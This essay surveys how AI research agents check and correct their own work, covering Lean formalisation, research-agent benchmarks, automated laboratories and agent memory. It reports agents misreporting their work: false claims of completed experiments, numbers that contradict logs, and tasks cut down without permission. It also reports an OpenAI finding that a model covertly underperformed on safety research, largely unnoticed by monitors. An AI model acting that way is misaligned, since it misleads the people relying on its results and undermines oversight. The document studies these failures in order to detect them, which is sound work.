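Lean cannot tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The intended theorem requires positive numbers. An agent that tried to prove this version would get error messages indefinitely, and none of them would show that the statement was the problem.

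The opposite mistake, a statement weaker than intended, is more dangerous because it may have a valid proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematics problems. About 45% came with Lean code. According to Xena, of the 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

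The manuscripts without code had no such check. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, and the model could have tried to repair it before release. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew only three of the roughly 400 unchecked papers, but one day is too short to establish how many contain errors.

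Checking a statement can take a lot of work. When Xena was published, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that were not in Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the essential definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

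The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* had reported a formal statement of it in 2025, before the proof existed. Nobody could therefore have fitted the statement to the proof. A harness can provide the same protection by setting the formal statement before the agent starts work and blocking edits to it.

### Fifteen problems without an answer key

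For most computational research, people have to write the acceptance conditions themselves. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. The resulting 15 problems cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published an answer to any of the 15.

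Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed task description. It had to produce a new paper with the code and execution logs behind it. The scientists also set conditions for success, which Lee and colleagues turned into checklists for grading. The task description stated all these conditions.

A submission was valid only if it passed every integrity, completeness and sufficiency item. The integrity items covered whether the work was trustworthy, for example whether the numbers in the paper matched the logs. The completeness items covered the required files and records, and the sufficiency items covered the scientist's conditions for success.

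The agents had internet access, no time limit and, on six problems, eight data-centre processors. Whenever an agent ended its session, the harness restarted it in the same workspace and had it assess its work. The harness did this up to five times, stopping early if the agent judged its submission complete. Programmers call this procedure the Ralph Wiggum loop.

None of the 135 submissions from nine agents was valid, and 114 failed the integrity check. The table shows five of the agents. The last two columns give counts out of each agent's 15 submissions.

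| Agent | Integrity items passed | Other items passed | Submissions passing every integrity item | Submissions passing at least 90% of sufficiency items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |

Strict grading partly explains the score of zero. An agent with an independent 84% chance of passing each item on a 20-item checklist would pass all 20 only about 3% of the time. But strictness doesn't explain the weaker agents' integrity failures. When Lee and colleagues required submissions to pass only 90% of the integrity items, six of the nine agents still had no submission that passed.

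The most common integrity failures were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and false claims of completed work (68). Some of these could be careless copying rather than invention, but either would mislead a reader who relied on the paper. Newer models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4% of integrity items, compared with 59.5% for Opus 5.

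Completeness was a problem for every agent. Required files or records were inadequate in 128 submissions, and only one submission, from GPT-6 Astra, passed every completeness item. Across different problems attempted by the same agent, running time had no detectable association with the share of items passed.

### The checker that copied the mistake

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to find out why self-review had achieved so little. In 58, the agent checked its work too leniently, either by treating a narrow check as proof that it had met a broad requirement or by accepting a result despite contrary evidence. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement but reported it as a limitation or carried on with a weaker solution. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission, for instance by running fewer experiments.

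In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. This program took its list of experiments from the launcher, so it reported "41/41" complete although four planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on this report in its later reviews, so those reviews could not reveal the gap.

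The launcher and the checker made the same mistake because one had copied the other's list. This is the extreme case of two verifiers that miss the same errors. If the checker had taken its list from the original plan, it would have found the four missing experiments.

In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on one split of the data but did worse when fitted to the full dataset. The method also missed its efficiency target and performed worse on all three additional materials. After substantial attempts to improve it, the agent wrote a paper that acknowledged these shortfalls, then checked that its experimental records were complete. This final check could not show that the method worked.

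### Four attempts to produce a paper

An earlier case study, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), shows how an experiment can change while an agent tries to get it to run. It describes four attempts to produce machine-learning papers with as little human help as possible. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages such as forming hypotheses, planning and evaluating results, while Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. Three attempts failed, and the fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

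One of the failed projects was meant to combine two published methods for planning in a simulated world. Training was so slow that the run hit its time limit after 1% of the steps. The coding agent then replaced the planned method with a simpler, standard one instead of dealing with the time limit. The new program might have run well, but it no longer tested the original idea. A harness that checks only whether a program finishes would count this as a successful repair.

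The evaluation stage also missed clear failures. Agents went ahead with comparisons when the baseline was performing 95% below its published level, which made the comparisons meaningless. Trehan and Chopra traced some of the unjustified claims of success to the evaluator reading the coding agent's summaries, which emphasised positive signs, instead of the raw logs.

They drew their conclusions from only four projects and did not test their remedies separately. The models are also old by late 2026. But much newer models made similar mistakes in the audited runs in *Into the Unknown*, including changing the task without being asked and trusting the agent's own summaries too much.

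### What an AI reviewer can judge

The successful paper had one human reviewer and three AI reviewers. The human and two AI reviewers gave it a 4, a borderline acceptance, and noted its limited scope and weak comparisons. The third AI reviewer gave it a 6, a strong acceptance, and found no significant weaknesses. An agent that stopped revising after this last review would not have learned about the limited scope or weak comparisons, though one paper can't show how often AI reviewers miss problems.

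A reviewer who sees only the paper also can't tell whether the experiments took place. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks. They therefore gave their own judge, GPT-6 Astra, the code and logs as well as the paper. It graded each submission four times, and an item passed only if at least three verdicts were positive.

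The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with those of the scientists who had proposed the problems. Each scientist read three anonymous AI-written papers, and the researchers split the comments into separate criticisms.

| Subject of the criticism | Criticisms | Covered by the checklists | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
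| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

Multiplying the last two columns shows that the judge picked up about 78% of the weaknesses and only 48% of the criticisms about quality. One scientist objected that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how it had motivated the new method, but the judge gave the same paper high marks for engaging with the literature because it contained detailed comparisons. An AI reviewer with a good checklist is therefore useful for finding unmet requirements, but much less useful for deciding whether a study is worth publishing.

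Because this comparison is based on criticisms, it shows how often the judge found real faults but little about how often it reported faults that weren't there. It also can't show whether GPT-6 Astra graded its own submissions fairly, because it used papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had the best scores in the benchmark, and its lead may be real, but a judge from another developer would make that lead more convincing.

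Having the same judge grade a submission again is a weak test of whether the grade is right. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of 52 submissions the same overall grade four times in a row, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Lee and colleagues chose Astra for this consistency, but they point out that a consistent judge can still disagree with experts.

### Running an experiment until it works

When an experiment gives a disappointing result, an agent can look for a fault or rerun it. If the program loaded the wrong data, fixing that and rerunning the experiment is self-correction. Rerunning an unchanged experiment with new random numbers corrects nothing, because the agent has not identified an error.

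If a new training method has no effect but each test has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, ten independent runs have a 40% chance of producing at least one false success. An agent that reports only the successful run will present it as having a 5% chance of occurring by luck, and a reader who sees only that report can't tell that the run was one of ten.

Reporting only the best of several runs should greatly lower a reader's confidence in a positive result. Suppose that one in ten ideas works, and that a test detects a working idea 80% of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 5% of the time. After a single planned run, a positive result has a 64% chance of being real. If the agent may try ten times and report the best run, nearly every working idea will produce a success, but so will 40% of the useless ones. The chance that a reported success is real then falls to 22%.

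Proof search is different because the checker almost never accepts a wrong proof. If the false-positive rate is zero, extra attempts can't produce a false success, so an agent can fail ten thousand times in Lean without making the proof that finally passes less reliable.

An agent can also bias its results by checking its code for faults only when its method loses to the baseline. Each fix may be correct, but bugs that favour the method will remain because the agent accepts wins without checking them. The agent should apply the same checks to wins and losses, preferably before it sees which method won.

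Lee and colleagues fault agents for giving up on unmet goals, and further work might well have improved GPT-5.6 Sol's method. But an agent that keeps adjusting a method until it passes on the same test data may only fit the method to the quirks of that data. The agent needs separate data for development and should use the final test set only once.

### What agents leave out of their reports

A correction loop can't respond to a problem that the agent has noticed but not reported. In November 2026, OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

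The other form is weak effort. According to OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the prompt called the work safety research and about 16% when the prompt called it capabilities research. The gap was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance, and the company did not find the exact cause.

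These two problems need different checks. A missing file leaves a trace in the execution log, so a harness can compare the log with the final report. But an agent that makes a half-hearted attempt can log it accurately, so that comparison may not reveal the problem. OpenAI measured the difference in performance by giving the model comparable tasks described in two ways. A research team could similarly include an occasional task with a known solution and check whether the agent performs as well as it should.

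### Plans, logs and independent reruns

A plan that the agent can't later change gives every check a fixed reference. It should list the experiments, the measure of success, the number of runs and the conditions for stopping. A program can then look for missing experiments without relying on the launcher's list, and a reader can see when the agent has replaced a method with a simpler one. *Into the Unknown* required such records, including, in some tasks, a timestamped plan written before the evaluation. Most agents did not keep adequate records even though they were instructed to, so the harness should enforce the requirement.

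If the plan allows ten runs, the agent can report all ten. It can also lower the false-positive rate allowed for each run from 5% to 0.5%, which brings the chance of any false success in ten runs back to about 5%.

Every number in a paper can also be traced to a log. The harness can save the raw output of each run and use a program to fill in the paper's tables, so the model never copies a figure itself. A second program can then flag any number in the text that has no matching log entry. This would catch many of the contradictions that Lee and colleagues found. It can't show that the experiment was the right one, because a number from a faulty simulation also has a log entry. The harness should write the log, since an agent that writes its own can leave things out.

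An independent rerun tests whether a result depended on luck. In the ten-run example, 40% of useless ideas produce at least one success. If the harness then repeats each successful experiment once with fresh data, only 5% of those ideas will succeed again, which leaves 2% of all useless ideas. If the agent repeats the confirmation until it passes, useless ideas can again pass by luck.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate research and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Without execution records, readers also can't tell how many attempts came before the published one.

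Rerunning the same code repeats any mistake in it, even with new data or a new random seed. A rerun wouldn't have revealed that a coding agent had replaced the planned method, and it can't correct a wrong formula. To catch such errors, someone has to read the code or write a new program from the plan, which means doing much of the work twice.

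## Correcting experiments in automated laboratories

An agent that repeats a chemical reaction cannot restore the exact starting conditions, as it could when rerunning a simulation. The second run uses fresh material, perhaps from another bottle, and the instrument may have drifted overnight. If the results differ, the agent has to work out whether its idea was wrong or something in the laboratory changed.

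*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the cycle of an automated laboratory, often called a self-driving laboratory. Software summarises what is known, chooses the next experiment and translates it into a protocol, a list of steps that machines can carry out. Robots and instruments run the protocol and take measurements, which an analysis program turns into results. The software then updates its model and chooses another experiment.

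Automated laboratories often choose experiments using Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that predicts the result of each untried experiment and how uncertain that prediction is. It then picks an experiment that looks promising or informative. A language model can set up this search, monitor it and intervene when something goes wrong.

One reason not to leave every choice to the language model is that it may ignore experimental results, and then it can't use them to correct itself. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gupta and colleagues in which agents performed about as well with randomly shuffled results as with the real ones. These agents were evidently relying on what they had learned in training.

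### Explaining a surprising result

Suppose an agent predicts that 100 milligrams of a salt will dissolve in a litre of water, and the instrument reads 103. The prediction may be wrong, but so may the protocol, the instrument or the sample. Each possibility needs its own check:

| Possible fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | It reads 3% high | Measure a reference solution of known concentration |
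| Sample | The salt contains a more soluble impurity | Prepare a new sample from another batch |
| Protocol | The water was too warm, so more salt dissolved | Compare the temperature log with a second thermometer |
| Hypothesis | The predicted solubility is too low | Once the other checks pass, test the prediction at another temperature |

The reading may also be off by chance. If $d$ is the difference from the prediction, $\sigma$ the random error of one reading and $n$ the number of independent readings, the difference in standard errors is

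$$z = \frac{d}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}$$

If each reading has a random error of 2%, a single reading 3% from the prediction is 1.5 standard errors away. If the prediction were right, about 13% of readings would be at least that far off by chance. If the average of four readings is also 3% off, the standard error falls to 1% and the difference is 3 standard errors, which would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

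The repeats make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not distinguish between the other four. An instrument that always reads 3% high will still average 103 after a thousand readings of a solution that contains 100. More repeats would make the instrument's error look like stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

If an agent measures one sample four times, it averages out only the instrument's random error. If it prepares four separate samples and measures each, it also averages out differences in preparation. Neither approach removes an error that all four measurements share. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several sources of such error, including instruments that drift, reagents that vary between batches and protocols with systematic effects.

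A second kind of measurement can reveal errors that repeating the first would miss. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes an automated synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended product. Mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, could not tell the two apart, so the system continued to the next reactions and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), whose signal depends on how a molecule's atoms are arranged.

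### Separating protocols from device control

An agent can check for a protocol fault only if it knows what the machines actually did. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that records the machines' actions and limits what the agent can change. The agent writes the protocol, but only drivers that engineers have reviewed can move the hardware. A driver is the software that controls one device, and each of its commands does one thing, such as dispensing a given volume.

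The agent lists the available machines and their commands, then writes a protocol from those commands. PUDA checks that each command exists and has the required inputs, with values of the right type and within the allowed range. It then sends the commands to the devices. Every response includes a status, a completion time, any returned data and, if something went wrong, an error code or message. PUDA stores these with the run and step numbers, so the agent can see which step failed and revise the protocol from there.

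The agent can't rewrite a driver during an experiment. It may propose a change between experiments, but the new version becomes available only after review and a restart. This prevents a hasty repair to one protocol from changing how a pump works in all the others.

In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, an agent dispenses a thick liquid, weighs it, compares the weight with the target and adjusts the next volume. This corrects pump errors but depends on an accurate balance. If the balance reads 3% high, the agent will settle on about 3% too little liquid, and weighing again on the same balance will not reveal the error. Ren and colleagues say that PUDA does not calibrate instruments or guarantee that every command is safe. Several laboratories have used it, but Ren and colleagues do not report testing how often agents recover from failures with it.

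### A missing reading and a real zero

Möller and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that an agent can repair a physical experiment while it is under way. Their agent, Óptima, sets up and supervises Bayesian optimisation. In one test, it searched for a mixture with a contact angle of 65° ± 1°, made from water, ethanol and a detergent. The contact angle is the angle at which a droplet's edge meets the surface under it.

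The optimiser once suggested 60% ethanol, which the laboratory could not make from its stock solutions. The program recorded this as an angle of 180°, as if the mixture had performed terribly, and the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Later, two mixtures with 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best found so far, gave no reading. The program also recorded these as 180°, which pushed the search away from a promising region.

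The experimentalist found that a backlight had shifted slightly, so the camera software could no longer trace the droplet's outline. Nobody told the agent, but when it reviewed the results, it recognised that the program should treat a failed measurement as missing data, not as a bad result. With the operator's approval, it restarted the search from the 18 valid results. The new program would retry a failed measurement up to twice and then leave the value blank.

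The best angle improved from 71.4° at the start to 68.1° in the corrected search. For the last experiment, the agent chose the highest ethanol concentration the laboratory could make, about 50%, and got 67.8°. It concluded that mixtures of the two ingredients probably could not reach 65° and recommended repeat measurements and a different mixture. The session took 2 hours and 38 minutes and cost $15.45 in model use.

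A person found the physical fault, and the Óptima agent found the error in how the program recorded it, though Möller and colleagues credit Óptima with identifying and correcting the measurement failure. The correction was still useful because the best result came from the high-ethanol region that the first false 180° reading had steered the search away from. With only one such session and no comparison run using the old recording rule, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the correction. The retry rule was not tested because no measurement failed after the restart.

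In a second test, Óptima ran a light-driven reaction in a flow reactor. The first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, although the analysis software had marked the measurement as valid. The reaction might have made no product, or the software might have missed it. When the operator asked the agent to investigate, it retrieved the raw NMR data and confirmed that the instrument had completed all 32 scans. The spectrum showed a strong signal from another compound but nothing above the background where the product should have appeared. The instrument was evidently detecting signals, so the zero was probably real.

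The best yield then rose from 30.0% in the six starting experiments to 58.8% after 23 valid experiments. An earlier campaign directed by people had reached 63.9% when it had used the same budget for consumables, and 70.9% after 50 experiments. The agent's campaign cost 13% less overall and had only two experiments with zero yield, compared with 27 in the earlier campaign. The agent aimed for both high yield and low resource use in 14 experiments and for yield alone in only three, so its lower yield does not show that it was a worse optimiser.

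Möller and colleagues also describe a less successful case, from a catalyst study by Cooper and colleagues in which a language model concentrated on a narrow set of mixtures and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. With the same budget of 160 experiments, a team of experts found a catalyst more active on average than those from two runs with the model.

### Deciding when to report no value

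The analysis of a measurement can fail even when the instrument works. Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026), in *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, gave an agent 203 archived measurements of light transmission through thin films of gallium oxide. A fixed program fits a straight line to part of each curve and calculates a measure of optical quality from the line's slope. It accepts the fit only if $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, is at least 0.995.

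The program returned a value for 183 films and failed on 20. The agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, could retry each failed analysis up to three times by adjusting the fitted region or the threshold, but could not change the data or the formula. It obtained values for 16 films and reported no value for the other four. The curve for one of those four had several bends and no clear straight section, so any line through it would have been arbitrary.

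In 13 of the 16 recoveries, the agent lowered the threshold, and in nine of these it changed nothing else. In those nine cases the threshold stayed between 0.989 and 0.994, which still requires a close fit, and the agent could check whether the value held steady when the fitted region moved slightly. But lowering the threshold until a result passes is risky, and no independent measurement confirmed the recovered values. The agent also accepted all 183 values from the original program. Wakabayashi and Ogawa acknowledge that the study does not show whether the agent could detect an analysis that finishes normally but gives a wrong answer.

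### The dispute over A-Lab's new materials

A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, ran into that problem on a larger scale. In November 2023, its developers announced that it had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted in 17 days, according to Chemistry World. Its robots mixed and heated powders, using recipes from models trained on published syntheses.

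A-Lab checked each product by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off the regularly spaced atoms in a crystal and produce a pattern of peaks. Machine-learning models predicted which compounds were present, and an automated program adjusted their structures until the calculated pattern fitted the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. If the target made up more than half of the product, A-Lab counted the synthesis as a success. Otherwise, it tried another recipe.

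After a failure, A-Lab revised its recipe by working out which ingredients had reacted with each other and looking for a route that avoided unhelpful intermediate compounds. For one calcium iron phosphate, a route that left more energy to drive the final reaction raised the yield by about 70%. The revised version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports better recipes for nine targets, six of which had yielded nothing at first. The evidence for these improvements comes from the same diffraction analysis that critics challenged.

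In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined 43 claimed successes, including two that had needed human help. They concluded that none of the materials was new. Some fits were very poor, and some patterns matched mixtures of known compounds better than they matched the target. Three compounds were correctly identified, but other researchers had already reported them.

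The most common problem was disorder. In the predicted crystals, each element had its own positions, but in many real crystals two elements share the same positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can have nearly identical diffraction patterns, especially if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. They argued that a new material can be claimed only if known materials cannot explain the pattern.

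Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality [X-ray diffraction] refinement on these samples", according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. But he maintained that the paper's purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In the revised paper, Szymanski and colleagues claim 36 successes out of 57 targets and class four more as inconclusive. They describe the targets as new to the laboratory, meaning absent from the data used to train its recipe models, and they count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. They checked the patterns by hand and say that, in all 36 cases, only a fit that includes the target is satisfactory.

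The revision addresses the objection about novelty mainly by dropping the claim. The two groups still disagree about what some samples contain, and diffraction alone may not settle that. The more serious issue for an agent is that A-Lab stopped looking for a better recipe as soon as it accepted a product based on its analysis, so when it accepted one wrongly, it made no further attempt to correct the recipe.

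### Recognising a hazard

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce material or put people at risk. An agent that corrects an experiment by raising the temperature or adding more reagent therefore has to recognise when the change is dangerous. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 164 tasks set at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, using images from cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists.

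Each task belongs to one of four levels of risk. The agent should carry out harmless tasks, check or correct itself on low-risk ones, stop and alert someone at moderate risk, and refuse at high risk. Models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions and, in a separate test, described the hazards and wrote a plan in their own words. The safety score averages the measures from the second test. These are some of the results, in per cent:

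| | Multiple choice | Safety score | Correct on moderate- and high-risk tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with relevant training | 92.0 | 87.3 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 77.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2 | 51.2 | 72.1 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 54.3 |

Multiple-choice accuracy predicted the other results poorly. Of these four models, o3 had the highest multiple-choice score, but it underestimated the danger in 45.7% of the riskier tasks. Models also tended to overlook transparent glassware, a serious weakness in a laboratory.

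The safety score may exaggerate the gap between models and people. Part of the score measures how closely a model's list of hazards matches the annotators' list, so a model loses points for naming a real hazard that the annotators left out. The benchmark also grades answers and plans rather than physical actions, and stronger models have appeared since March 2026. Even so, the results are a good reason not to rely on the agent alone to recognise danger.

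### Safety checks on paper and in use

*Safe-SDL* proposes several layers of checks between an agent's plan and the hardware. Before an action, the system reserves the equipment, simulates the action and tests the predicted result against fixed limits. During the action, a control barrier function adjusts any command that would move the system towards a limit too quickly.

For a reactor with a maximum temperature $T_{\max}$, a simple version of this rule is

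$$\frac{dT}{dt} \le \gamma\,(T_{\max} - T)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how cautious the controller is. With a limit of 100 °C and $\gamma$ of 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 1 °C per minute at 90 °C, and by 0.2 °C per minute at 98 °C. The controller changes the agent's command only as much as the rule requires.

The rule works only if the thermometer is accurate and the controller has enough cooling power. Once a reaction produces heat faster than the reactor can remove it, no allowed command will keep the temperature down, so the system simulates the plan before running it. In an example from *Safe-SDL*, an agent plans to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the system rejects the plan, and the agent revises it to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

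*Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented intervention but gives a timeline of the case and no trial results. Its wider argument relies on other groups' benchmarks and on existing systems that use some of the same ideas. The mathematics can guarantee safety for a system that fits its assumptions, but it doesn't show how often the complete design would stop a dangerous experiment or block a safe one.

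Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, build a similar safety check into a larger framework. They are explicit about how much of it existed in October 2026:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Control software, device connections and event log | Built, but not yet tested end to end by replaying a complete run |
| Model that issues robot movements and instrument commands | Designed, not trained |
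| Safety checks before and during actions | Designed, with no safety statistics from hardware |
| Benchmark covering dilution, titration and deliberately caused faults | Tasks and measures defined, no full results |

The framework's most useful idea for self-correction is to label the first event that prevented a run from finishing. The label distinguishes a wrong proposal by the model from an invalid command, an unavailable machine, a device fault and a safety stop. For example, if the safety check blocks an excessive temperature, the agent should revise its plan and leave the heater alone.

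These labels cover only runs that failed or stopped early, so they would not reveal a pump that finished every run but always delivered too little. Zhang and colleagues plan to detect this error in the benchmark by comparing the average delivered volume with the target. They warn that variation between samples can be low even when every sample is wrong by the same amount.

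## Carrying lessons from past failures to new attempts

Knowing which fault stopped one run helps the next only if the harness saves that information and later copies it into the model's prompt. Dong and colleagues use "short-term memory" for information an agent keeps within one task and "long-term memory" for information it keeps across tasks.

Suppose a robot drops a glass. The harness could save this failure in several forms:

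| Stored as | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | Camera images, grip force and commands | It is long, and the model may miss the cause |
| Written lesson | The glass slipped because the grip was loose | The diagnosis may be wrong |
| Rule | Hold all glassware firmly | It may cover objects it shouldn't |
| Tested program | A grasping routine that has worked before | It may fail in conditions unlike the test |

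Reflexion adds its latest lessons to the next prompt and drops older ones. An agent with a larger memory has to search it, usually for stored tasks that resemble the new one. The agent also needs a way to remove lessons or stop using them.

An agent can reuse lessons more easily when it retries the same task than when it tries a different one, because facts about that task usually still hold. A note that the lamp is on desk 1 helps in the same room but could mislead the agent in another.

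### Retrying a failed repair

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues collected 181 failed repairs by GPT-5.4 mini. The model had made six attempts at each of 75 bugs in 12 Python projects, with at most eight responses per attempt, and had failed at least once on 52 of the bugs. For each failure, the harness restored the original code and ran five retries with different prompts. One prompt included a shortened transcript of the failure, another included a lesson the model had written from that transcript, and a third included a program-generated digest of the failing tests, error lines and edited files.

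| Added to the retry prompt | Passed the bug's tests | Also broke no other test | Edited no source file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | 28.2% | 30.9% |
| Transcript | 39.2% | 33.1% | 13.8% |
| Lesson | 37.2% | 35.6% | 17.8% |
| Digest | 35.4% | 30.4% | 21.0% |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | 30.9% | 21.5% |

None of the gains over a plain retry is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the lesson runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 17.4. The lesson also did no better on the bug's tests than the transcript it summarised, although it required an extra model call.

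The clearest change with memory was that fewer retries ended without an edit. Memory did not noticeably help the agent find the right place to edit. In 93% of cases, the lessons named a file that the developers' fix had changed, but failed attempts that edited anything had already found such a file 95% of the time.

The agent might have kept working simply because the prompt mentioned a failure. To test this, Ye and colleagues ran a follow-up in which they added only a notice that the last attempt had failed. The notice made no significant difference. GPT-5.4 mini fixed 12.2 percentage points more of the failures with the transcript than with the notice (interval 4.2 to 20.0). This was the only significant result among twelve planned comparisons, so it is weak evidence that the details in the transcript matter.

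A smaller study could easily have given a misleading result. After the first 46 bugs, retries with the transcript had an 18.6-point advantage over plain retries, which looked significant (p = 0.007). On the other 29 bugs, they did 5.9 points worse. Ye and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a seven-point gain would take 106 to 210 bugs with failures, two to four times as many as they had.

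### Repeating a wrong diagnosis

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, searched old logs of GPT-3.5 Reflexion agents for cases where an agent kept writing the same lesson. In 16 of 50 ALFWorld tasks that had needed at least one reflection, most of the reflections were near-copies of earlier ones. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the harness restated the task before every trial.

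When the researchers reran the 16 tasks without memory, the agent solved two of them in the first trial. With its stored reflections, it had needed seven trials for one and eight for the other. It failed the remaining 14 tasks even without memory, so the reflections were clearly harmful in at most two cases.

Dixit and colleagues report that none of the 16 tasks were solved with the original memory, but also that these tasks took 7.6 trials on average to solve, which is hard to reconcile. None of the 121 reflections named the right object. A mismatch between logs and tasks could also explain such a uniform result.

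To fix this, they had a program list the failed or repeated actions so that the model didn't have to find them itself. The share of reflections that named the right object rose to 86%, partly because the new prompt restated the task. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory.

### From one task to the next

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues used ExpeL to extend Reflexion's approach to new tasks. Dixit and colleagues write that in ExpeL, a model turns past attempts into general rules and votes on them. They warn that a false rule with two votes in its favour can become entrenched and affect every later task.

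Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, use reflections to train the model as well as to advise it. After each attempt, the model estimates how much of the task it completed, predicts whether it succeeded and writes a lesson. The estimate $\phi$, between 0 and 1, adds to the reward for success:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} + \max(0,\ \phi - \Phi)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the agent's best average success rate on that task so far. A shopping agent that finds the right product but buys the wrong size can therefore earn a partial reward until it succeeds regularly.

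The harness stores each lesson with its task, the full record of the attempt and the outcome. It retrieves lessons with the highest score:

$$S = \alpha\,(\text{similarity}) + (1-\alpha)\left(u + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}\right)$$

The usefulness $u$ starts at 0.5 and moves towards 1 when an attempt that uses the lesson succeeds, or towards 0 when it fails. $N$ counts all retrievals and $n$ counts retrievals of this lesson. After 1,000 retrievals, the square root adds 2.6 for a lesson retrieved once and 0.5 for one retrieved 25 times. Since $u$ can't exceed 1, the formula strongly favours rarely retrieved lessons.

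This preference turned out to matter. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on WebShop, averaged over three training runs.

| Training method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 66.9% |
| The same, with rewards discounted over time | 74.7% |
| Plus lessons from similar tasks | 70.1% |
| Plus lessons chosen by similarity and usefulness | 69.5% |
| Plus the preference for rarely used lessons | 78.6% |
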